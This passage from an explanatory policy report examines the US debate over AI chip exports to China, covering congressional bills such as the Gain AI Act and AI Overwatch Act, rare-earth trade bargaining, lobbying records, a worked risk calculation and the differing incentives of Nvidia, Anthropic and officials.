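Neither side's arguments, as Lin recounts them, depend on competition with China, though Amodei raised it in his public refusal in February. He said that AI should help democracies defeat autocratic rivals, and that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He presented Anthropic as an ally in that contest, one that objected only to two particular uses of its AI.

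Several specialists in the rivalry, including the newsletter ChinaTalk and the export-control experts Saif Khan and Martin Chorzempa, joined a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Clearinghouse's court record. Hegseth gave the clearest sign that losing Claude could hurt the military when he praised its "exquisite capabilities" three days before ordering the military to give it up. How much the military has lost depends on how well OpenAI's and Google's models do the same work, and neither side has published a comparison.

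## Why has Congress sought tighter rules than the White House?

Congress gave the president the power to license exports, and since 2025 members of both parties have tried to take part of it back. President Trump has used that power to approve chip sales in return for a share of the revenue, and has bargained over export controls in trade talks with Beijing. His critics in Congress want limits in law, which he could not trade away. But BIS has written all the main limits on AI chip sales to China since 2022, and Congress had enacted none of its own by 9 December 2026.

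A president negotiating with China has to weigh chips against tariffs, farm exports and metals, while a senator voting on a chip bill can consider chips alone and doesn't have to replace whatever China withholds in response. Lawmakers also tend to learn about export licences late, because the records are normally confidential. They saw from the H200 decision how quickly an administration can reverse a policy that exists only as a regulation.

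### Trading chips for rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Manufacturers need some of them for the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and fighter jets, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of seven of these metals and the magnets made from them. Carmakers soon ran short, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week.

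The United States and China agreed to a truce in Geneva in May, then accused each other of breaking it. The United States stopped American companies from selling chip-design software to China. After more talks in London, China promised to approve more rare-earth shipments, and in early July the United States lifted the software restriction. Less than two weeks later, the administration said Nvidia could sell its H20 chip to China again. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in the talks.

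The same thing happened that autumn. At the end of September, BIS extended the Entity List to the subsidiaries of listed companies. On 9 October, China announced much wider rare-earth controls, which would have covered foreign products containing even traces of Chinese metals. Three weeks later, Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and each side suspended its new rule for a year. The American suspension runs out in January, so the two governments could soon be bargaining over the rule again.

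Critics say Beijing has learned from this that it can get American controls lifted by withholding metals. They also say the exchange is uneven, because China can later stop shipping magnets but Washington can't recall chips that Nvidia has delivered. Trading away a control may lead allies to doubt that security ever required it, which would make it harder to persuade the Dutch government to restrict ASML. The Biden administration publicly opposed such trades. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in Beijing in August 2023 that she had refused a Chinese request to relax export controls because the United States did not negotiate on national security.

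The case for bargaining is that magnets also matter for security, since American arms makers need them and new mines and refineries take years to build. The government also lost little by giving up the software restriction, which it had imposed only weeks earlier and probably meant to trade. The H20 concession is harder to defend on these grounds, because the government had told Nvidia that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that risk had not changed between April and July.

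The argument resumed during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, also a Democrat, said Congress should set the policy by law and that Jensen Huang should be "nowhere near the negotiating table". A White House spokesman replied that Democrats had done nothing while the Biden administration let critical technology flow abroad, and that Trump's export controls were the most rigorous in modern history.

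Both sides exaggerated. Nvidia sold weakened chips to China under President Biden, but it did so because the chips fell below a published threshold, and Beijing gave nothing in return. The current administration has loosened the rules on chip sales but tightened those on rented computing power.

Trump had bargained with export controls before, and Congress had objected then too. In 2018, during an earlier trade dispute, he lifted a ban on American sales to the Chinese telecoms maker ZTE after Xi raised it with him. The Senate voted to restore the ban in that year's defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, but House and Senate negotiators removed the provision.

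### The Gain AI Act

The Gain AI Act of 2025 failed at the same stage. Its lead sponsor was Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, and Warren supported it. To get a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China or another "country of concern", a company would have had to certify that it had already offered them to American customers and had no backlog of American orders. The Senate included the measure in the defense bill it passed in October 2025.

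Microsoft publicly supported the act, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's cloud business had told Senate staff that it supported the act too. Anthropic also supported it. All three companies buy or rent huge numbers of AI chips, so the act would have given them priority over Chinese buyers.

Nvidia said the bill addressed a nonexistent problem because the company never kept American customers waiting in order to supply foreign ones. That claim is hard to reconcile with its finance chief's remark in November that cloud providers were sold out. Even the weakened chips Nvidia makes for China take up factory capacity that could make chips for American customers.

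On 3 December 2025 Huang met President Trump and then Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. He told reporters that the Gain AI Act would harm the United States even more than the AI Diffusion Rule, President Biden's system of worldwide caps. Nvidia had led the lobbying against the act with the White House's support, according to The Business Times. The final text of the defense bill, published on 7 December, left the act out. The next day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

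Five weeks later BIS put a similar condition into its own rule on the H200, so the administration seems to have objected more to Congress requiring that Americans be served first than to the policy itself. BIS can drop the condition from its rule at any time, but only Congress could have removed it from a law.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Lawmakers responded to the H200 decision with the AI Overwatch Act. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the House version in December 2025, and his committee approved it 42 to 2 the next month. Banks leads the effort in the Senate. The act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, The Business Times reports.

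This would not reduce Nvidia's current licensed sales, because BIS has never approved a Blackwell chip for China. It would remove an option that the president has considered using in future trade talks. In August 2025 he said he might allow a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% less power, and before meeting Xi that October he said they might discuss Blackwell.

If the president signed the act at the end of December 2026, its 18-month ban would end around the end of June 2028, almost seven months before his term does. By then, Nvidia will have been selling Blackwell chips for more than three years. The H200 was about two years old when he approved it for China, so the ban could expire just as an administration would be inclined to make a similar exception for Blackwell.

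#### Who would have to act?

The act would also give Congress a say over licences. Mast's bill, H.R. 6875, would generally require a separate law for each licence, so a sale could not usually go ahead if Congress did nothing. A president who wanted to make a sale would need majorities in both chambers.

Congress reviews foreign arms sales, but a sale goes ahead unless both chambers pass a resolution against it, and the president can veto that resolution. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. If chip licences followed this procedure, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to block a licence the president was determined to approve.

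The descriptions of the 2026 defense bill are consistent with either system. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) refers to "greater oversight" of licensing. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House text would give Congress "power over advanced chip exports".

### Three bills in one

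In July 2026 senators prepared to add the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act to the defense bill. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling certain chipmaking equipment to China. A Chinese embassy spokesman said disrupting supply chains "serves no one's interest" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

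Both parties supported the bills. Roll Call reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March.

Much of the industry opposed tighter rules, though Anthropic was a notable exception among the big AI companies. On 3 September trade groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, urged congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill. They argued that even the impression of growing government control would make foreign customers distrust American technology. They also objected to the Match Act.

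Nvidia and AMD also lobbied the White House and senior Commerce Department officials. According to Mills, who cites Politico, they wanted the administration to get lawmakers to remove or soften the AI Overwatch Act and proposed changes to the Chip Security Act. They again argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's development of its own chips.

Recent experience only partly supports that argument. The research firm Bernstein projects that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market will fall from about 40% in 2025 to about 8% by the end of 2026, while Huawei's rises to about 50%. Nvidia lost much of that share while Washington was licensing its chips and Beijing was turning buyers away from them. The shift was well under way without a new law, though one might strengthen Beijing's resolve.

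#### What lobbying records show

Companies must tell Congress every quarter how much they spend on lobbying. In 2024, before the fight over the Gain AI Act, Nvidia reported $640,000 and Anthropic $720,000. Both reported several times as much in 2025. Microsoft and Amazon, which supported the act along with Anthropic, spend much more. In 2024 Microsoft reported about $10 million and Amazon more than $17 million.

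These totals are weak evidence of how companies lobbied on chips. A company lists the bills and agencies its lobbyists dealt with, but it doesn't have to divide its spending among them or state which side it took. Amazon's total also covers taxes, labour law and government contracts. Adding up the filings can also count the same money twice, because a company's total normally includes what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms report that money as income.

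Lobbying filings may omit the most valuable access. An executive who spends less than a fifth of his time lobbying does not have to register as a lobbyist. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, both attended the state dinner for Xi in September 2026, and a week later Huang was due at the White House for a meeting on AI with the president and the House speaker, Mike Johnson. No filing would show what they discussed. Trade association dues also obscure a company's position, since a member of the Information Technology Industry Council may disagree with one of its letters.

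### How the Huang hearings changed the politics

The Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls, so its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, was well placed to keep the bills out of the defense bill. In the first days of December 2026, shortly before he led the public hearing with Huang, he agreed to their inclusion.

The Megaspeed scandal did not create support for the bills, although the Business Times attributes their progress largely to that hearing, at which senators of both parties criticised Huang over Megaspeed. Scott had already agreed by then, and Republicans had accepted the bills as additions to the Senate's defense bill by September, two months before Huang resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The scandal probably made the bills harder to remove in the final negotiations, where the Gain AI Act had failed a year earlier, because anyone who helped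 Nvidia by removing them would now have to explain why.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, expects a bargain in which the president gets Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers get more control over chips. On 3 December, before the House published its text, he put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026).

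### Where the defense bill stands

Congress had neither passed the final defense bill nor sent it to the president by 9 December 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Progress of the defense bill |
|---|---|
| 16 June | The Senate Armed Services Committee sent its version to the full Senate |
| Mid-July | Senate Democrats blocked that version over the war in Iran |
| 22 July | The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 |
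| September | The Senate bill remained stuck, with no vote expected before the November elections |
| 8 December | The two chambers published separate final texts |

Lawmakers use the defense bill to pass many measures that might not get a vote on their own. The US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes all three chip bills. It also contains a ban on Chinese vehicles until at least 2042 and divisions on forests and water projects.

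Chris McGuire, who worked on President Biden's National Security Council, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the House text would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months. He said that negotiators had softened the Match Act, but that it would still bar American technology from several advanced tools that companies can now sell to China.

He added that the text would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. That could give the department a stronger legal basis, because its November rule regulates chip shipments, not rental itself. The House had already voted 369 to 22 in January for a separate bill on remote access.

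The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described the text it released on the same day as "negotiated language", but Cole (2026) reports in *Competing defense bills emerge* that the chambers had failed to reach a compromise. Both chambers must pass identical text before it can become law, so the chip measures could still be dropped. The Business Times expected Congress to pass them within days, but Cole's report, published a few hours later, is less optimistic. Any bill that this Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

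Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill, because he wants the military spending and money for the war in Iran. West is probably right, but Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. In 2026 he said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him the SAVE America Act, a voter identification bill that had stalled in the Senate (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Overriding another veto would take two thirds of the votes in each chamber, and the House version won barely half in July.

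## Why do companies and officials weigh the same costs differently?

Nvidia, Anthropic, Congress and the White House all want the United States to lead in AI, and they still disagree about whether selling chips to China helps. Some of that is a dispute about facts, such as how fast Huawei can improve. But people who agreed on every measured fact could still disagree about a sale, because they might differ on:

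- who bears the cost of selling, or of refusing to sell
- how many years ahead to look
- how fast AI will advance and spread
- whether it would be worse to arm a rival or to create one.

### Private gains and public risks

A company learns the cost of an export control almost at once. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion within a week of hearing that its H20 chip would need a licence.

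The harm from selling is much harder to see. Suppose a Chinese laboratory uses licensed chips to train a model that helps China's navy find submarines. American officials might not find out for years, and they could never be sure that the laboratory would have failed without the chips. Taxpayers, allies and sailors would bear most of the loss, and Nvidia's shareholders only a small part. Economists call this an externality, because the sale harms people other than the buyer and seller.

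Companies have some stake in security. Nvidia depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so a Chinese attack on the island would hurt it more than almost any other American firm. But its executives report results every quarter. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he had spent 30 years on technology and growth and had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough "until recently". Two days earlier, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, had called Huang "very naive" about China, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026).

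Refusing a sale can also harm the public interest. If a ban helped Huawei become the main supplier to other countries, Nvidia would lose customers and Washington would lose influence in those countries. The fact that a sale can harm people other than the buyer and seller therefore doesn't settle the argument in favour of controls.

### A worked example

If Nvidia sold China $10 billion worth of chips at a 60% margin, the company and the Treasury would share $6 billion in profit. If Nvidia paid the government 25% of the price and then the standard 21% corporate tax on the remaining profit, the Treasury would get about $3.2 billion and Nvidia $2.8 billion.

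Now suppose that the sale makes a $1 trillion national loss more likely, for instance because China gains a decisive military advantage. The country breaks even if the sale raises the probability of that loss by:

$6 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points

Both amounts are invented, and the break-even point depends heavily on the size of the loss. For a $10 trillion loss, it falls to 0.06 points.

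Nvidia's calculation would be different. If its shareholders would bear 2% of the national loss, or $20 billion, its $2.8 billion share of the proceeds would offset a rise of 14 percentage points in the risk of that loss. The company could accept every figure in the government's calculation and still be willing to take more than 20 times as much risk as the government would.

Companies and governments may also discount future losses at different rates. If the loss would come in ten years, a government that uses a rate of 3% a year values it at $744 billion today, which moves the break-even point to 0.8 points. A company that uses 10%, as it might for a risky investment, values the same loss at $386 billion and breaks even at 1.6 points.

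However, refusing a Chinese buyer might cost very little, because Nvidia has more orders than it can fill. If another customer would pay $9 billion for the same chips, the US gives up only $1 billion by refusing, and the break-even point drops to 0.1 points.

#### Refusing can also raise the risk

Huang argues that a ban speeds up Chinese chipmaking. If he is right, refusing the sale also makes the $1 trillion loss more likely, so the country should compare the two risks. It gains from selling if:

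$6 billion > (risk if sold − risk if refused) × $1 trillion

The three people in this table all put the risk at 5% if the sale goes ahead. They disagree only about what happens if the US government blocks it.

| | Risk if sold | Risk if refused | Difference | Net result of selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent of the sale | 5.0% | 4.0% | +1.0 points | $4 billion loss |
| Cautious supporter | 5.0% | 4.6% | +0.4 points | $2 billion gain |
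| Firm supporter | 5.0% | 5.5% | −0.5 points | $11 billion gain |

The decision to ban or allow chip sales depends on the difference between the risk that the chips would help China's military and the risk that a ban would help Huawei. Each side tends to talk about one of these risks, but evidence for one alone is not enough to justify a ban or a sale. Nobody can estimate the difference to within half a percentage point.

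### Which mistake would be worse?

When people can't measure a risk, they often try to avoid the mistake they would regret more. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared exporting advanced Nvidia chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). If that comparison is right, no profit could justify a sale. Moolenaar also left little room for weighing costs on the day Huang resigned. He said Nvidia's success was in the national interest, but that American companies should "never jeopardize our nation's security" by giving Chinese companies their most advanced chips, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026).

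Taken literally, a rule against adding to any catastrophic risk would forbid selling China almost anything useful. If refusing to sell also added to the risk, the rule would forbid both choices.

Huang is more worried about losing the market. He accepts that national security requires some limits on sales, but he told lawmakers that the United States cannot "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

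Opponents of sales make a good point that the US government can refuse to allow a sale now and approve it later, but can't take back chips that have already been sold. Supporters can reply that developers who have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips may never return to American ones. That is possible, though the Chinese government is pushing developers towards Huawei regardless of US policy.

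### How soon will AI matter?

Amodei made the case for urgency in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He observed that models improve steadily with more computing power. As an illustration, he said a model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods reduce the cost of a given result, by his guess about fourfold a year, but developers spend the savings on stronger models. AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would therefore still need millions of chips, and he thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Because such AI could help build its successors, a temporary American lead might become a lasting one.

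If decisive AI abilities are that close, computing power today matters most. In the worked example, refusing a sale would add little to the risk, because Huawei could not catch up in time to affect the outcome.

Anthropic, Amodei's company, gave a slightly later date in May 2026. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028 and argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

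Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied about two weeks later with *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* in his newsletter, ChinAI. He makes fun of the moving date, but his main objection is that electricity and other general-purpose technologies took decades to spread through economies and armies. Electrification changed armies mostly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through spectacular new weapons. Ding also doubts that China would be quicker to adopt AI, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

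Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the benefits of the controls shrink and their side effects matter more. China would have time to build an advanced chip industry and supply chains that later controls could not reach. Beijing also seems to expect a long contest. According to Brookings, its "AI Plus" programme aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services.

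Events since May have favoured Amodei's view of the speed of technical progress. AI now does part of the work of building its successors, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dates a drastic acceleration to about the summer of 2026. That doesn't answer Ding's point about adoption, which depends on how fast organisations can change. Ding cites an OpenAI team that built a product without any handwritten code but, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work.

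How long adoption takes probably depends on the use. Anthropic says Firefox's developers, with early access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker could start using a model that finds software flaws just as soon. An army that wants to reorganise its supply lines around AI has to retrain people and replace equipment, and Ding's history is the better guide to how long that takes. The argument for urgent controls is therefore strongest where the main danger is hacking.

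#### The argument for market share

As President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks took a third view. In August 2025 he wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off, in which one model would improve itself and leave the rest behind, had been wrong, and that the leading models were clustering at similar levels. If no developer can pull far ahead, it matters more whose chips and models the rest of the world uses. The first principle in Huang's December statement expresses the same aim: the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology.

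Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also argues that the race is not winner-take-all, because models are becoming interchangeable. It notes that the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month in 2025.

This shows that customers switch easily, but not that chips have stopped mattering. Most of the models those customers chose between came from developers with huge amounts of computing power. Sacks also wrote a year before the acceleration that Amodei describes.

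Ding's position only partly supports Sacks and Huang. Market share is more valuable in a long contest, but Beijing's import limits keep American companies from gaining much of it in China. Ding's expectation of slow change weakens the case for controls, but it doesn't prove that sales would work.

### Do companies' positions follow their money?

They mostly do, though the companies have not all been equally explicit about chip controls.

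| Company | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Allow sales to China within government limits | Sells AI chips |
| AMD | Similar to Nvidia's | Sells AI chips |
| Microsoft | Serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and avoid caps on friendly countries | Buys chips and sells cloud services abroad |
| Amazon | Serve American buyers before Chinese ones, according to press reports | Buys and designs chips, and has invested in Anthropic |
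| OpenAI | Doubts that chip controls work | Buys chips and competes with Chinese developers |
| Anthropic | Tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Buys chips and competes with Chinese developers |
| Meta | Keep open models free of restrictions | Buys chips, has published models and sells advertising to Chinese companies |

#### The chip sellers

Huang's second principle is that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Yet he opposed the Gain AI Act, so he seems willing to promise this priority but not to let Congress enforce it. His third principle, support for open models, also suits Nvidia, because thousands of companies can run these models on their own hardware, which makes Nvidia less dependent on a few large buyers.

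China now provides so little of Nvidia's revenue that short-term profit poorly explains Huang's persistence. He may sincerely think sales to China help the United States. He may also fear that Huawei will use a protected home market to become a serious competitor elsewhere, which would be both a national and a commercial concern.

Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, made a similar argument to a Senate committee in May 2025. She said that if other countries could not adopt American chips, they would turn to alternatives, which would improve with use.

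#### The chip buyers

At the same hearing Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the most important factor in the AI race would be whose technology the rest of the world adopted. His argument was similar to Huang's, but within months Microsoft supported the Gain AI Act, which Nvidia opposed. Both positions help Microsoft. It sells cloud services in many of the countries to which the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip exports, and it competes with Chinese companies for Nvidia's chips.

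Amazon has the same interest in getting chips sooner, but the evidence that it supported the act is a press report, which is weaker than a public statement.

Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters in August 2025 that his instinct about chip controls was "that doesn't work", because China might build its own factories or find other ways around them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products and face the same Chinese competitors, so a wish to hold those competitors back can't fully explain why only Anthropic campaigns for strict controls. But OpenAI has other interests. It is a partner in the Abu Dhabi data-centre campus, and a month after Altman's remark Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in the company.

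Meta has said more about open models than about chips. In April 2025, though, Mark Zuckerberg said export controls had forced DeepSeek to spend time on engineering work that American developers could skip, which implies that the controls were having an effect. Meta has a reason to stay out of the dispute, since it earned about $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024, roughly 11% of its revenue.

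#### Anthropic

Anthropic asks the government for tighter controls on computing power, action against distillation and help with exporting American AI. All three would help its own business. In its preferred scenario for 2028, Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in "a narrow group of autocracies". That would protect democracies from dependence on Chinese AI, but it would also remove Anthropic's cheapest competitors from most of the world.

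Some critics attribute Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's support for AI restrictions on China to self-interest. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that Amodei wanted to consolidate control over AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026). Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) makes a similar accusation. These critics are not neutral either, since Palihapitiya co-hosts a podcast with Sacks and *Global Times* is a Chinese state newspaper.

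Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic means what it says. Amodei was arguing for stronger controls before DeepSeek's R1 drew wide attention to Chinese competition. At Davos in January 2026 he said Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor, so it had less to gain then from hindering one. He made his North Korea comparison only two months after Nvidia, a major supplier of AI chips, had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and a company thinking only of money would probably have been more careful not to offend Nvidia.

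The commercial motive has grown since then. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, giving customers a strong model they could run themselves. Amodei responded to critics by saying he opposed selling chips to China, not open models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026).

In September he proposed that AI developers slow down together, and said they could do so without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within a day, while Huang had already opposed a slowdown, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. A slowdown is safer for American developers if Chinese ones can't catch up in the meantime, so the plan gives Anthropic security and business reasons to want controls.

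Anthropic's factual claims therefore need outside evidence as much as Nvidia's do, though none of this shows whether the controls work. For example, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation. Outsiders can't check the second figure without the companies' account records.

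### What officials gain and fear

Voting for chip controls carries little political risk for a member of Congress. In a Pew survey in spring 2025, 77% of Americans had an unfavourable view of China, and the cost of lost chip sales falls on a few companies and their shareholders. A scandal makes such a vote even easier. Moolenaar, who had long wanted tighter controls, used his statement on Huang's resignation as an opportunity to urge Congress to pass export controls in the defense bill.

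A president has more reason to notice lost sales because Nvidia's shares make up a large part of many Americans' retirement savings, and a fall in their price makes news the same day. According to ABC News, Nvidia reinstated Huang at President Trump's behest.

The government's 25% share of H200 sales creates another incentive. Last quarter's sales would have earned the government roughly $600 million, about 0.05% of quarterly federal revenue. That is too little to drive policy, but a president can easily present the payment as a good deal for taxpayers.

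Bargaining also affects how officials describe a risk. A negotiator benefits from calling a control essential before the talks and unimportant after giving it up. Officials described the H20, for example, as a supercomputing risk in April 2025 but as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip in July. Before Xi's visit in September 2026, President Trump played down calls to regulate AI and said America was ahead of China, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026). Saying the lead is safe makes it easier for a president to offer concessions.

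Some officials may also be thinking about their next job. Chhabra (2025), who worked on technology policy in President Biden's National Security Council before joining Anthropic, told the Senate that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to protect the American lead. Ding writes that many of the people best qualified to criticise Anthropic's paper now work at the company or hope to. Nothing suggests that Chhabra changed his views for the job, but when companies hire the experts in a small field, fewer independent critics remain.

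#### Avoiding blame

A licensing officer who approves a sale can get into trouble if the chips end up in a weapons laboratory, but one who refuses a harmless sale will probably never hear about it again. Officials therefore have a reason to refuse or delay sales, even when the expected benefit is larger than the risk. Pressure from superiors can reverse this incentive, as it apparently did when the head of BIS urged his staff to speed up H200 approvals.

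After a failure, officials have reason to direct attention away from themselves. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) reports that on 22 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted to know who at Nvidia had known about possible compliance failures, while Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wanted Howard Lutnick to explain how the Commerce Department had enforced its rules. Both questions are reasonable, but only Kennedy's is about the government's own conduct.

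The same problem arose over the June order against Anthropic's models. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The head of BIS later cited the models' risks instead, and both may have been reasons for the order. But blaming Anthropic's behaviour let the administration defend the order without publishing its evidence that the models were dangerous.
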